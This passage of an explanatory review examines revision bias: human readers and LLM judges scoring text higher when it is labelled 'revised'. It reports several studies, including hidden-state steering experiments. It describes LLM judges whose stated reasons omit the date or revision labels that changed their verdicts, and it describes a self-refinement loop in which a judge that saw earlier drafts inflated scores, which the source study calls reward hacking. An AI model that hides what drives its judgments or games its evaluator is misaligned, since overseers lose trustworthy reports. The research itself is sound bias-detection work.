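A new café of the same quality, which everyone has visited once, would still average 6. The café and its numbers are invented, but two experiments with 769 and 805 participants supported the predictions of the paper's model. This process requires time and a history of choices, so it cannot explain why someone who sees two drafts for the first time prefers the one marked "revised". It might help explain how people come to believe that newer things are better.

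The explanations lead to different expectations about when a preference should appear. The table draws these out from the logic of each one.

| Explanation | Preference expected when | Little or no preference when |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about revisers | Someone changed the text on purpose | The reader distrusts the reviser |
| "Change" heard as improvement | The label mentions change without giving its direction | The label states that the change did harm |
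| Mere newness | One version is more recent, even if nobody revised it | Both versions have the same date |
| Effort heuristic | The revision took a lot of work | The revision took almost none |
| Learning from experience | The reader tried the older option and dropped it | The reader meets both versions for the first time |

A revision label combines several cues, so several of these processes could operate together. An experiment could separate them, for example by giving all raters the same text but telling some that its author revised it last year and others that she wrote it yesterday and never revised it.

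### When older things have the advantage

Eidelman and colleagues found that people thought better of acupuncture when it was described as older. They also found that people preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, and that this preference was stronger when the requirement had supposedly been in place for longer. Desiraju cites a similar result for medicines, in which people preferred an older drug to a newer one even after learning that the two were equally effective and affordable.

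Whether people prefer the old or the new may depend on what they expect from the product category. The American Marketing Association's *When Do Consumers Prefer Newer Brands over Established Ones?* summarises an analysis of Amazon sales data and seven experiments. It contrasts chocolate, where buyers might favour a maker founded in 1826, with virtual-reality headsets, where a younger company might have the advantage. The preference for older brands weakened as people expected more innovation in the category, because they cared less about stability and more about excitement. A category's innovativeness helped younger brands only when people were choosing between brands they did not know.

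Extending this from brands to texts is conjecture, but it would explain why a revision label might help a student's answer and count against a famous speech, which readers expect to stay the same. Familiarity may also matter, since a reader who knows and likes the original has less reason to rely on a label.

Owning the earlier version can also turn people against an upgrade. In *My Brand Is Moving Away from Me*, Peck (2022) describes five studies that she and her colleagues published as *An Unintended Consequence of Product Upgrades*. Upgrades made a brand more attractive to non-owners but less attractive to owners. Owners of tablets, iPhones, cameras and speakers felt that the brand was leaving them behind, and car ownership data showed that owners were more likely to switch brands when a newer model of their car came out. These studies measured attachment to a brand, so an owner could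 dislike the upgrade and still think it was the better product.

The MBA students, by contrast, thought well of their revised résumés, but they had made the changes themselves. Peck's team found that owners felt less distant from a speaker brand after giving it advice, which suggests that taking part in a change makes it easier to accept. If the same is true of writing, an author may resent an editor's version of her paragraph, while readers who never saw her draft may rate that version more highly for being revised.

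## Scores that LLM judges give to answers described as revised

LLM judges differ in how they react to a revision. When Ye and colleagues showed six judges a refined answer together with its history, four raised their scores slightly and two lowered theirs by more. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the label more cleanly by leaving each answer unchanged and adding a one-sentence note that called it carefully revised. The note led a small open model to raise its scores by about three quarters of a point on a ten-point scale. The paper does not report the note's effect separately for the other six judges it tested.

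### A refined answer with and without its draft

Ye and colleagues were the first to measure the effect. Their framework, CALM, tests judges for twelve biases by changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. For the refinement test, they collected 500 questions, 200 from TruthfulQA, 150 from CommonsenseQA and 150 from Quora-QuAD. They wanted open-ended questions about the humanities, social sciences or general knowledge, because refinement could substantially improve answers to such questions.

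The paper illustrates the test with three conditions. A weak original answer gets 6 points, the refined answer alone gets 7, and the refined answer shown with the original gets 8. The error rate uses only the last two:

$$\text{ErrorRate}_{RA} = \frac{y'_{ref}}{y_{ref}} - 1$$

Here $y_{ref}$ is the score of the refined answer alone and $y'_{ref}$ is its score with the history. A positive rate means the history raised the score. The illustration gives $8/7 - 1$, about 14%, but no judge's actual scores rose by as much as 3%.

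| Judge | Refined answer alone | With history | Change in points | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 | +2.22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 | +1.69% |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 | +1.35% |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 | +1.19% |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 | −3.22% |
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 | −5.48% |

The six changes almost cancel out, averaging −0.005 points. But Ye and colleagues write in their discussion that the LLM "consistently scored refined answers higher". If that refers to the effect of the history, it is wrong for two of the six judges. They may have meant that refined answers scored higher than the originals, or been describing the examples in their case studies. The table gives no score for the original answers, so it can't be used to check the first of these readings or to compare the effect of the history with the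 improvement from refinement itself.

The first version of Ye and colleagues' paper, from October 2024, made the mistake easier to miss because it defined the error rate as an absolute value. ChatGPT's drop appeared as 5.80 and GPT-4o's as 3.33, with no minus signs. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 showed whether scores rose or fell, but kept the sentence about consistently higher scores.

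Some of the changes are small enough to be noise. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness, so a judge could give the same answer different scores on two occasions. Ye and colleagues measured this instability for choices between two answers, but the table of refinement scores has no margins of error. A rough calculation shows what they might look like. Suppose the differences between an answer's two scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over 500 answers, the margin of error on the average change would be

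$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.13$$

The rises for Qwen2 and GLM-4 would then fall within the margin, and those for Claude-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo would barely exceed it. The drops for GPT-4o and ChatGPT would be well outside it. The 1.5 is an assumption, but the two drops would be the most reliable results in the table with any similar value.

The percentages also make harsh judges look more biased. ChatGPT's drop of 0.29 points is about 5.5% of its low starting score, but the same drop from GPT-4-Turbo's 8.31 would be 3.5%. The change in points is therefore a better way to compare judges.

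None of these changes measures the effect of the label alone, because the history includes the earlier draft, which can make the revision look better by comparison or draw attention to faults that remain. The refined answer's own wording may also suggest that it was revised, in which case adding the history affects the score less.

### A note under an unchanged answer

Xu and colleagues removed the draft from the comparison. They had a pool of six models answer 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks. They then added a bracketed note to the end of each answer, although nobody had revised it: "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined." The judges rated the answers from 1 to 10 with and without the note. They always gave their most probable output, so random variation between runs did not affect the ratings.

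In the notation of the two-by-two design, this compares $Y_{OR}$ with the rating of the same original without a label, so the word "original" cannot cause a difference.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the average score rose from 5.84 to 6.61. The average of the shifts for the nine benchmarks is +0.78 rather than +0.77 because of rounding. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so Cohen's d is roughly 0.5.

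The judge had plenty of room to raise its scores because its instructions described it as very strict and reserved a 7 or higher for truly exceptional answers. GPT-4.1, for example, gave unlabelled answers an average of 8.46 under a lenient prompt and 5.27 under the strict one.

The same experiment included six other changes meant to make an answer look better. Each figure below is the change in Llama-3.1-8B's average score.

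| Change to the answer | Shift in score |
|---|---|
| Note saying it was carefully revised | +0.77 |
| More neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 |
| Slightly longer text | +0.16 |
| An invented academic citation | +0.02 |
| The prefix "GPT-4:" | +0.01 |
| Note naming a positively viewed social group | −0.19 |
| Note saying most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 |

The note about reviewers in the last row had the same bracketed form and position as the note in the first row and also praised the answer, yet it lowered the score. So a note or praise alone does not explain the higher score in the first row.

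Still, "carefully revised and professionally refined" implies care and professional skill as well as revision, and either could raise a judge's score. The citation and the "GPT-4:" prefix had almost no effect, which suggests that a hint of expertise is not enough to produce the rise, but neither mentioned a professional editor. Calling the answer just a "second draft" might well have raised scores by less.

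The note's position also matters, because the note appeared inside the markers around the response and the judge could have read it as part of the answer. In a refinement loop, a similar statement would usually come from the developer's prompt, where a judge might trust it more or ignore it as routine.

The prompt template also has a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's formal description of the task includes both. The template may be abbreviated. If the judge did not see the question, it had less information than most judges do, and the note would have had more influence on its score.

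Each score is a whole number, so an average rise of 0.77 can also come from different combinations of gains. Of 100 answers, 77 might gain one point, or about 26 might gain three, with the rest unchanged. Xu and colleagues note that many of their changes did not affect the score. They also report a rank correlation of 0.81 between scores with and without the refinement note. If every answer had gained the same amount, the ranking would not have changed and the correlation would have been 1. A developer who attaches the same note to every answer therefore can't assume that the ranking will stay the same.

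### Two figures that do not fit together

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate experiment on held-back test questions, Xu and colleagues report that the note shifted Llama-3.1-8B's scores by a Wasserstein distance of 0.382. This is the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to turn the set given without the note into the set given with it. The difference between the two averages can't exceed this distance, so the average rise on those questions was at most 0.382, about half of the 0.78 in the full data.

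A different mix of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The test questions covered all nine benchmarks, and many came from GPQA, SocialMaze and BBQ, where the note raised scores by 1.15, 0.74 and 0.74 in the full data. The two measures also agree well for most of the unfavourable changes. For example, the negative refinement note has a distance of 0.594 and lowered the average score by 0.57.

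Another result suggests that the larger figure, a rise of about 0.78 points, is more likely to be correct. On the test questions, five of the favourable changes, including the refinement note, raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 0.243, or about 1.22 points in total. In the full data, the other four changes add up to only 0.36, which would leave about 0.86 for the refinement note. If the note had added only 0.38, the other four would have had to add 0.83, more than double their total in the full data. However, the paper does not explain the discrepancy, and the true effect could be half as large.

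### Where the note made the most difference

The effect varied widely across benchmarks. The middle column shows how much the "carefully revised" note changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores. The last column shows the effect of a second note, which called the answer "raw AI output".

| Benchmark | "Carefully revised" | "Raw AI output" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.15 | −0.85 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | +1.08 | −0.79 |
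| MMLU (academic subjects) | +0.92 | −0.71 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +0.79 | −0.53 |
| SocialMaze (social reasoning) | +0.74 | −0.42 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | +0.74 | −0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +0.62 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.41 | −0.31 |

Xu and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 0.07 for each figure and advise against interpreting differences below 0.15. The order of neighbouring rows therefore means little, but the difference between GPQA and GSM8K is far too large to be due to chance.

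The two columns rise and fall together, with unfavourable notes hurting most where favourable notes helped most. The judge may have relied on the notes when it could not assess the answer itself. A model of this size can follow a simple arithmetic word problem far more easily than a graduate-level chemistry problem. This explanation would match the earlier suggestion that labels influence human judges less when they can check the result.

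The room that scores had to move on the scale explains the pattern less well. If answers to the science questions had started with low scores, they would have had more room to rise but less room to fall, yet their scores moved further in both directions. Starting scores near the middle of the scale could allow that, so the explanation based on difficulty is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require comparing easy and hard questions whose answers received the same score without a note.

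### A note that says "raw AI output"

The negative note reads, "This is raw AI output that has not been reviewed by any human." It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 0.57 points. The note also states that an AI wrote the answer and that no person checked it, so the drop doesn't measure the penalty for being a first draft. The note would be true even if an AI had rewritten the answer ten times. For comparison, the prefix "GPT-2:", which names an old and weak model, lowered scores by 0.38.

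A proper opposite of "carefully revised" would be a description like "This is a first draft". Without such a description, the two shifts do not show whether a judge raises scores for revision more than it lowers them for a lack of revision.

The favourable note about revision moved scores more than the unfavourable one, which makes the claim of revision the clearest exception to the general pattern. For most of the other changes, the unfavourable version had the larger effect. Saying that most reviewers disliked an answer, for example, cut its score by 1.56 points, while saying that they liked it did not raise the score at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges lower scores for bad signs more readily than they raise them for good ones.

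Xu and colleagues also tested whether such notes affect people's ratings. Three graduate students in computer science compared 250 pairs of answers for refinement, one with the note and one without. Their average rating for overall quality was 2.99 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the note had too much effect on the LLM judge's scores.

The comparison between the students and the LLM judge is weaker than it looks, because the students saw both versions and could tell that the answers were word for word the same, whereas the judge scored one answer at a time. The paper's discussion of the students' ratings also concerns the unfavourable notes, so the result may not apply to "carefully revised". The result also fits poorly with *The Revision Bias*, where people preferred a supposed revision that was identical to the original. A fairer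 test would have shown each student only one answer, with or without the note, and asked for a score out of ten.

### Whether a label can change which answer wins

Changes in scores do not show directly whether a label would lead a judge to pick the wrong answer, because that also depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. If a judge scores a correct answer 6.5 and a wrong one 6, a label that adds 0.78 to the wrong answer's score would put it ahead, but the wrong answer would still be behind if the correct one had scored 8.

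*BiasScope* studies choices of this kind, using pairs in which one answer is better. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse answer to include a feature that might sway a judge, while trying to keep the answer's outcome the same. If the judge then picks the worse answer more often than it did before the rewriting, *BiasScope* adds the feature to a library of biases.

This method would suit a refinement label well, since the experimenter would only have to put the label on the worse answer and count the judge's mistakes. But the paper's main results are averages over all the biases the method found for each judge, so they give no estimate for refinement alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5% across 29 biases, which is slightly worse than guessing. A bias's inclusion in the library is also weak evidence of a strong effect, because any increase in errors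 is enough to qualify.

The results raise a doubt about whether checkable answers protect a judge. In *BiasScope*, Llama-3.1-8B's errors rose most in mathematics, from 26.6% to 42.3%, whereas the refinement note affected the same model least in school mathematics. Both results can be right. Mathematics started with the lowest error rate, so it had the most room to get worse. The rewriting in *BiasScope* also changed the answers themselves, and a misleading solution may sway a judge more than a note under a correct one.

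### Differences between judges

Xu and colleagues tested seven judges but report separate scores for each type of change only for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other six, they report an average over five favourable changes, including the refinement note.

| Judge | Five favourable changes | Unfavourable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.243 | −0.853 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.175 | −0.935 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.152 | −0.870 |
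| GPT-4o-mini | +0.098 | −0.685 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.082 | −0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.065 | −0.545 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.020 | −0.360 |

GPT-4.1 may still respond to revision labels, even though its average change across the five modifications was only +0.020. If the other four had no effect, the refinement note added 0.10. If some of them lowered its scores, the note could have added more.

The paper says in one place that the average covers five changes, but its description of the statistical tests refers to all seven. If the average covers seven, and the other six affected GPT-4.1 as they affected Llama-3.1-8B, the refinement note would have had to add about 0.43 to produce the same +0.020. Both calculations rest on assumptions, and their results differ by a factor of four, so we can learn very little from the published average about how GPT-4.1 responds to this note.

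The table suggests that Llama-3.1-8B is not representative of the other models. It has the largest favourable average of the seven, and its refinement shift accounts for most of that average. If the note contributed a similar share elsewhere, its effect on the larger models would be well below 0.78. The team also examined the hidden states of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, where the note had a partly similar effect, but that does not show how much it changed their scores.

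Stronger models are not reliably protected from this bias, at least when the judge sees the revision history. Ye and colleagues found Claude-3.5 generally the most resistant to bias, yet its scores rose the most among their six judges when it was shown the history. Scores from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, both made by OpenAI, moved in opposite directions.

All thirteen judges in these two studies were available by 2025. Anyone using a newer judge could easily repeat the note experiment, which needs only one extra sentence per answer and a second round of scoring.

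## How the label acts inside an LLM judge and whether the judge admits it

Scores can show that a revision note influenced an LLM judge, but not how. To find out, researchers have studied the numbers a model computes on the way to a score and the reasons it writes for its verdict. A note seems to shift those numbers in a fairly consistent direction. In its written reasons, a judge seldom mentions labels that change its verdict, though researchers measured this with labels other than "revised".

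### A direction in the hidden state

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but researchers can treat the whole list as a point in space and see where it moves when the text changes.

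Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the judge gives its score. They did this twice for each answer, with and without a note, and subtracted one list from the other:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{with note}} - h_{\text{without note}}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and a note changed it from (3, 1) to (4, 3) for one answer and from (2, 5) to (3, 7) for another. Both differences are (1, 2), so the note shifts the hidden state in the same direction both times. Real differences vary from answer to answer, and the team summarised them in several ways, such as by averaging them.

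They estimated the direction only from pairs in which the note had moved the score at least two points the expected way. This makes a pattern easier to find, but the direction then describes cases in which the note worked. The "carefully revised" note raised scores by less than one point on average, so most answers can't have gained two points unless others lost some. The selected pairs also differ in the score the judge is about to give, not just in the note, so the direction may partly represent "higher score" rather than "revised".

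On a two-dimensional map of the hidden states at layer 25, plain answers formed a tight cluster and most answers with altered framing lay far from it. "Carefully revised" was one of the four cues on the map. The gap alone proves little, because different text has to produce different hidden states. A classifier could tell answers with unfavourable cues from plain ones almost perfectly, but Xu and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, since the classifier works even when the score stays the same.

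Estimates of the direction also match only partly across methods and models. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. Directions that the team estimated with different methods had similarities of 0.55 to 0.65, or angles of roughly 50 to 57 degrees. For "carefully revised", the directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B had similarities of 0.55 to 0.62 after the team aligned the three models' spaces.

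### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the direction affects scores, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden state directly. They left the prompt alone and added the direction at one layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then ran as usual and produced a score. In the two-number example, adding (1, 2) to a plain answer at (5, 2) moves it to (6, 4), roughly where the note would have put it.

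If the direction affects the score, adding it to the model's activations for a plain answer should change the score as the note would, and subtracting it for a labelled answer should undo the change. Any large addition might disturb the model enough to change its scores, so the team repeated the adding test with five random directions of the same size at the same layer.

The table gives the results for the two notes about refinement. The first three rows show Wasserstein distances between the scores with and without the push.

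| Test on Llama-3.1-8B | "Carefully revised" | "Raw AI output" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the note's direction | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Adding a random direction (average of five) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Adding a random direction (largest of five) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Subtracting the note's direction | Not part of the design | Removed 52% of the shift |

The "carefully revised" direction moved scores about six times as far as a random one, a clear difference but smaller than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract. Of the six cues compared, only an unfavourable note about other reviewers' opinions reached a factor of ten.

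The subtraction test is defined only for unfavourable cues. For "carefully revised", the paper therefore shows that adding the direction moves scores, but not that subtracting it brings an inflated score back down. Even for "raw AI output", subtraction removed only about half of the shift. The larger main results, including a shift of 3.43, come from cues unrelated to revision.

Xu and colleagues tuned each push to move scores as far as possible, provided that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of the answers did not change too much. The distance of 0.85 therefore measures how far a push in this direction can move scores under those limits. Its closeness to the 0.77 points that the note itself added does not show how much of the note's effect passes through the direction.

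Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost anything that affects the score. In a harder test, the team used the direction for a different cue. It moved scores 40% to 50% as far as the right direction did, and several times as far as a random one. So part of the effect is specific to the cue, but a good part seems to be shared by several cues, as would happen if the directions partly represented "higher score" or "lower score".

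Xu and colleagues describe the direction as sufficient to move scores, but they do not claim that it is the judge's only or natural route from the note to the score. Moving scores by adjusting the direction doesn't show that the note moves them the same way. The subtraction test has the same weakness, because a push that raises scores would offset a drop whatever its cause. To trace the natural route, researchers would have to follow the note's influence through particular parts of the model and check whether blocking those parts removes its effect. The paper names two methods for this, path patching and causal tracing, and leaves them to other work.

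### Reasons that leave the label out

Ye and colleagues call refinement-aware bias implicit because the judges gave similar justifications in different cases and never named refinement as a factor. The same judges openly favoured answers with citations, even invented ones.

This is the most direct evidence on revision and written reasons, but it comes from case studies, with no count of the explanations examined. It is also weaker evidence about judges whose scores hardly changed when they saw the revision history, since a judge that the history did not influence had nothing to mention.

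*The Silent Judge* measured how much labels giving a text's date influenced LLM judges and whether the judges mentioned those labels. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash each compared 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt gave the texts invented dates, describing one as "written recently (in 2025)" and the other as "written a long time ago (in 1950)". Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and each time chose one text and gave a short reason.

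GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when it carried the 2025 label and in 42% when it carried the 1950 label. The difference of 30 points is the verdict shift rate:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

*The Silent Judge* also defines this rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels change places, which can be larger than the formula's result. If 35 verdicts in 100 flipped towards the new text and 5 towards the old one, the total would be 40, but the formula would give 30. A rate of 30 therefore means that at least 30 verdicts in 100 depended on the label. None of the explanations in the study mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

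*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. The table shows the verdict shift rate for date labels and how often the judges' explanations mentioned the date.

| Judge | Shift, explanations | Mentions, explanations | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
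| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 37 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Every judge leaned towards the text labelled as new. The same group ran both studies and the GPT-4o figures are identical, so the extension is not an independent replication. The samples are small. In the earlier study, Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted by 16 points on explanations and 4 on stories. The shift on stories could easily be chance, because if the labels had no effect and four verdicts flipped, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

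The zeros in the table are harder to explain by chance. A judge with a 30-point shift that mentioned the date only when the date decided its verdict would mention it in roughly 30% of its explanations. GPT-4o, Claude-3-Haiku and Llama3-70B never mentioned it.

### How a date label differs from a revision label

Date labels and revision labels both mark one text as later than the other, which was enough to sway people in Jie and Li's experiments. But a date, like the word "newer" on the selfie stick, does not imply that someone tried to improve the earlier version. The two texts in each pair were also separate answers or stories, not versions of one text. The supposed gap between them was 75 years, while a second draft often follows the first within an hour.

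A date from 1950 can also be a reasonable cause for doubt, because an explanation of how the brain works may well be out of date after 75 years. A reader who couldn't check it might be right to prefer the recent one. This might explain why five of the six judges shifted more on explanations than on stories. Marioriyad and colleagues say that labels, including date labels, generally had more effect on stories, but their figures for dates show this pattern only for Claude-3-Haiku.

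The reported rates also don't show whether the judges favored "2025" or penalized "1950". For these reasons, the 30-point shift for dates gives no estimate of the shift for "revised" against "original". To measure that shift with the same design, an experimenter would need only pairs of drafts and the two new labels, and could then count how often the judges' explanations mention the revision.

### Why an explanation is a poor check

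The follow-up study also shows that a judge can mention a label that has little or no net effect on its choices. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its verdicts on explanations, but swapping the labels "Black" and "White" shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gemma-3-27B mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its verdicts and showed no net shift. Someone who read only the judges' stated reasons would have wrongly suspected these two of relying on ethnicity and wrongly cleared GPT-4o of relying on dates, at least in the overall pattern of choices.

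How often a judge mentions the label also depends on the task. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its verdicts on explanations and in none of its verdicts on stories, yet its choices shifted by more than 30 points on both. A developer who finds that a judge mentions labels on one task can't assume it will on another.

The prompt may partly explain the judges' silence about the date. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, then briefly explain why the chosen text was better. A date is not a matter of correctness or clarity, so a judge that followed the instructions closely had little reason to mention it. The prompt also listed the choice before the reason. An LLM writes its output from left to right, so a judge that kept to this order stated its choice before writing the explanation, and the explanation could not have produced the choice.

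Asking the judge to reason before scoring does not reliably solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning before the score. Under their strict prompt, unfavourable cues lowered its scores by 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without. Under the lenient prompt, they lowered its scores by 0.86 points with reasoning and 0.75 without. These are averages over all seven unfavourable cues, so reasoning could have a different effect when the only cue is a revision note.

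Other methods of detecting bias may miss the effect of a revision label. Ye and colleagues suggest having a model check the judging prompt for possible sources of bias before it is used. They tested this with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 on eight kinds of bias, but not on refinement. Xu and colleagues used hidden states to predict when an unfavourable cue would make a judge lower an answer's score by at least one point. On benchmarks it had not seen, their predictor ranked an affected judgment above an unaffected one about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that read only the text. But the predictor learned from falling scores, so this result does not show that it would notice a score that "revised" had raised. It also needs the model's hidden states, which users of most commercial judges cannot access.

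To learn whether a revision note affects a judge, a developer should therefore compare the judge's verdicts under different labels. In a real evaluation, someone could have read all of GPT-4o's explanations for the ELI5 pairs without finding any sign that the date mattered. Swapping the labels and running the judge again showed that at least 30 of its 100 choices depended on them.

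## What seeing the original beside the revision adds

Showing the original beside the revision, as in the revision-history test by Ye and colleagues, gives the judge a weaker text for comparison as well as the label. It also draws attention to the passages that changed, usually puts the revision last, and makes any extra length easy to see.

### Contrast, attention, order and length

An average answer looks better after a poor one. LLM judges may be prone to the same effect. According to *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a judge can rate the same response differently depending on which other examples it has seen. To isolate the effect of contrast, an experimenter would change only the draft and keep the revised answer and its label the same. Suppose a judge gives a revised answer about the Moon 8 points beside a draft full of errors and 7 beside a competent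 draft. The label cannot explain the extra point, because it was the same both times.

The two displays still differ in how many edits the judge sees, because a competent draft leaves less to change. Using an answer to a different question as the comparison text avoids this. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* uses such an arrangement to steady a judge's scoring. Before scoring an answer, the judge sees a scored correct answer, a scored incorrect answer, or one of each from another question.

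Attention to the edits could raise or lower a rating, since a reader who looks closely at a rewritten sentence may find a corrected equation or a new mistake. To test this, the experimenter would show the revision without the draft and highlight the changed passages. The control would be the same revision with unchanged passages of equal length highlighted.

The effect of order is hard to separate from the effect of the label, because people expect the original to come first and may assume the second draft is the revision even without a heading. Swapping two unlabelled drafts can therefore also change which one the judge thinks was revised. To separate the two effects, the experimenter needs to label the drafts explicitly and show them in both orders.

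The order in which a judge sees two options can by itself change many of its verdicts. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, as judges of edited pictures. In one test, the judges compared two edits of the same picture, neither of which was a revision of the other. Swapping the order of the edits reversed 60.9% of verdicts for Qwen3.5-Plus, the most affected judge, while repeating the question in the same order reversed 10.5%.

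Length can be hard to control, though it looks like the easiest of the four, because padding the original to match the revision may change what it claims. For *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model lengthened scientific sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence may not support. Most annotators thought the meaning had shifted in 67.4% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences. A filter for such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but one annotator in three still thought an added explanatory phrase usually changed the claim.

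Requiring that the better answer never be the longer one does not solve the problem either. RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, follows that rule, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that the preferred answer was shorter in 59.7% of its pairs. A judge that favored shorter answers would therefore beat chance. A better test would include real revisions of three kinds, those that lengthen the original, those that shorten it and those that keep its length the same, and would check whether the preference for the revision holds in each group.

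### The same answer as a reply or as an alternative

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, kept two competing answers the same and changed how a model received the second one. They sampled 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions and gave their reasoning. The researchers then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, choosing the pairs so that the first answer was right about half the time.

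In the conversational version, the model answered the question and a user then replied with the second answer. In the judging version, the model received the question and both answers in a single message and chose which it considered more accurate. The table shows how often each model adopted the second answer, first for all pairs and then for only those in which its original answer was correct.

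| Model | All pairs, follow-up | All pairs, side by side | Original correct, follow-up | Original correct, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
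| Llama-4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the second answer more often when it was presented as a follow-up, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often. On average, presenting the answer as a follow-up did slightly more harm than good, because it made models 14 points more likely to abandon a correct answer and 11 points more likely to abandon a wrong one.

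A blunt assertion swayed the models more than an argument did. When the user wrote only that the answer "should be" a particular option, the models adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. When the user instead asked them to assess the same option, again without giving any reasoning, they adopted it 24.1% of the time.

The heading "corrected answer" also implies that the first answer was wrong. If judges respond to it as these models responded to a confident user, they will accept bad corrections along with good ones, but nobody has shown that they respond this way. The second answers in this experiment came from another model, were not rewrites of the first answers, and were not labeled as revisions. The follow-up also had to come last, so its position could explain part of its success.

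How well the result generalizes depends on who wrote the original. A model that revises its own work has its first answer in the conversation, much as in the follow-up condition. A separate judge comparing two drafts by someone else is closer to the side-by-side condition, where the models switched less. Each question also had a single correct option, so the percentages are weak evidence about essays.

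The length of the follow-up may also matter. When Kim and Khashabi cut half the sentences from its reasoning, adoption fell from 56.1% to 43.3%, but the cut also removed arguments. When another model scored the quality of the reasoning in 319 pairs of answers, the second answer tended to have the better reasoning when it succeeded. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to add words that contributed no argument.

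### Essays that improved for the judge who had seen the drafts

The closest early evidence on repeated revision is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by Pan, He and colleagues (2024). "Reward hacking" means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. The researchers started with 23 college application essays by human writers and had one copy of a model rewrite each essay five times, while another copy gave feedback and scores from 1 to 10. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

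Three kinds of judge scored the essays. The judge in the loop could see earlier rounds, including its own comments and scores. A second judge used the same model but saw one essay at a time, with no history. Human annotators, mostly with a humanities background, also read one essay at a time, and none saw two versions of the same essay. Three annotators scored each version.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the original essays about as the annotators did but scored the rewrites much higher. The annotators' scores did not rise as much, and they fell in the last round. The judge without the history gave scores close to the annotators'. On the individual criteria, scores from the annotators and the judge in the loop both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores levelled off after one rewrite or later declined.

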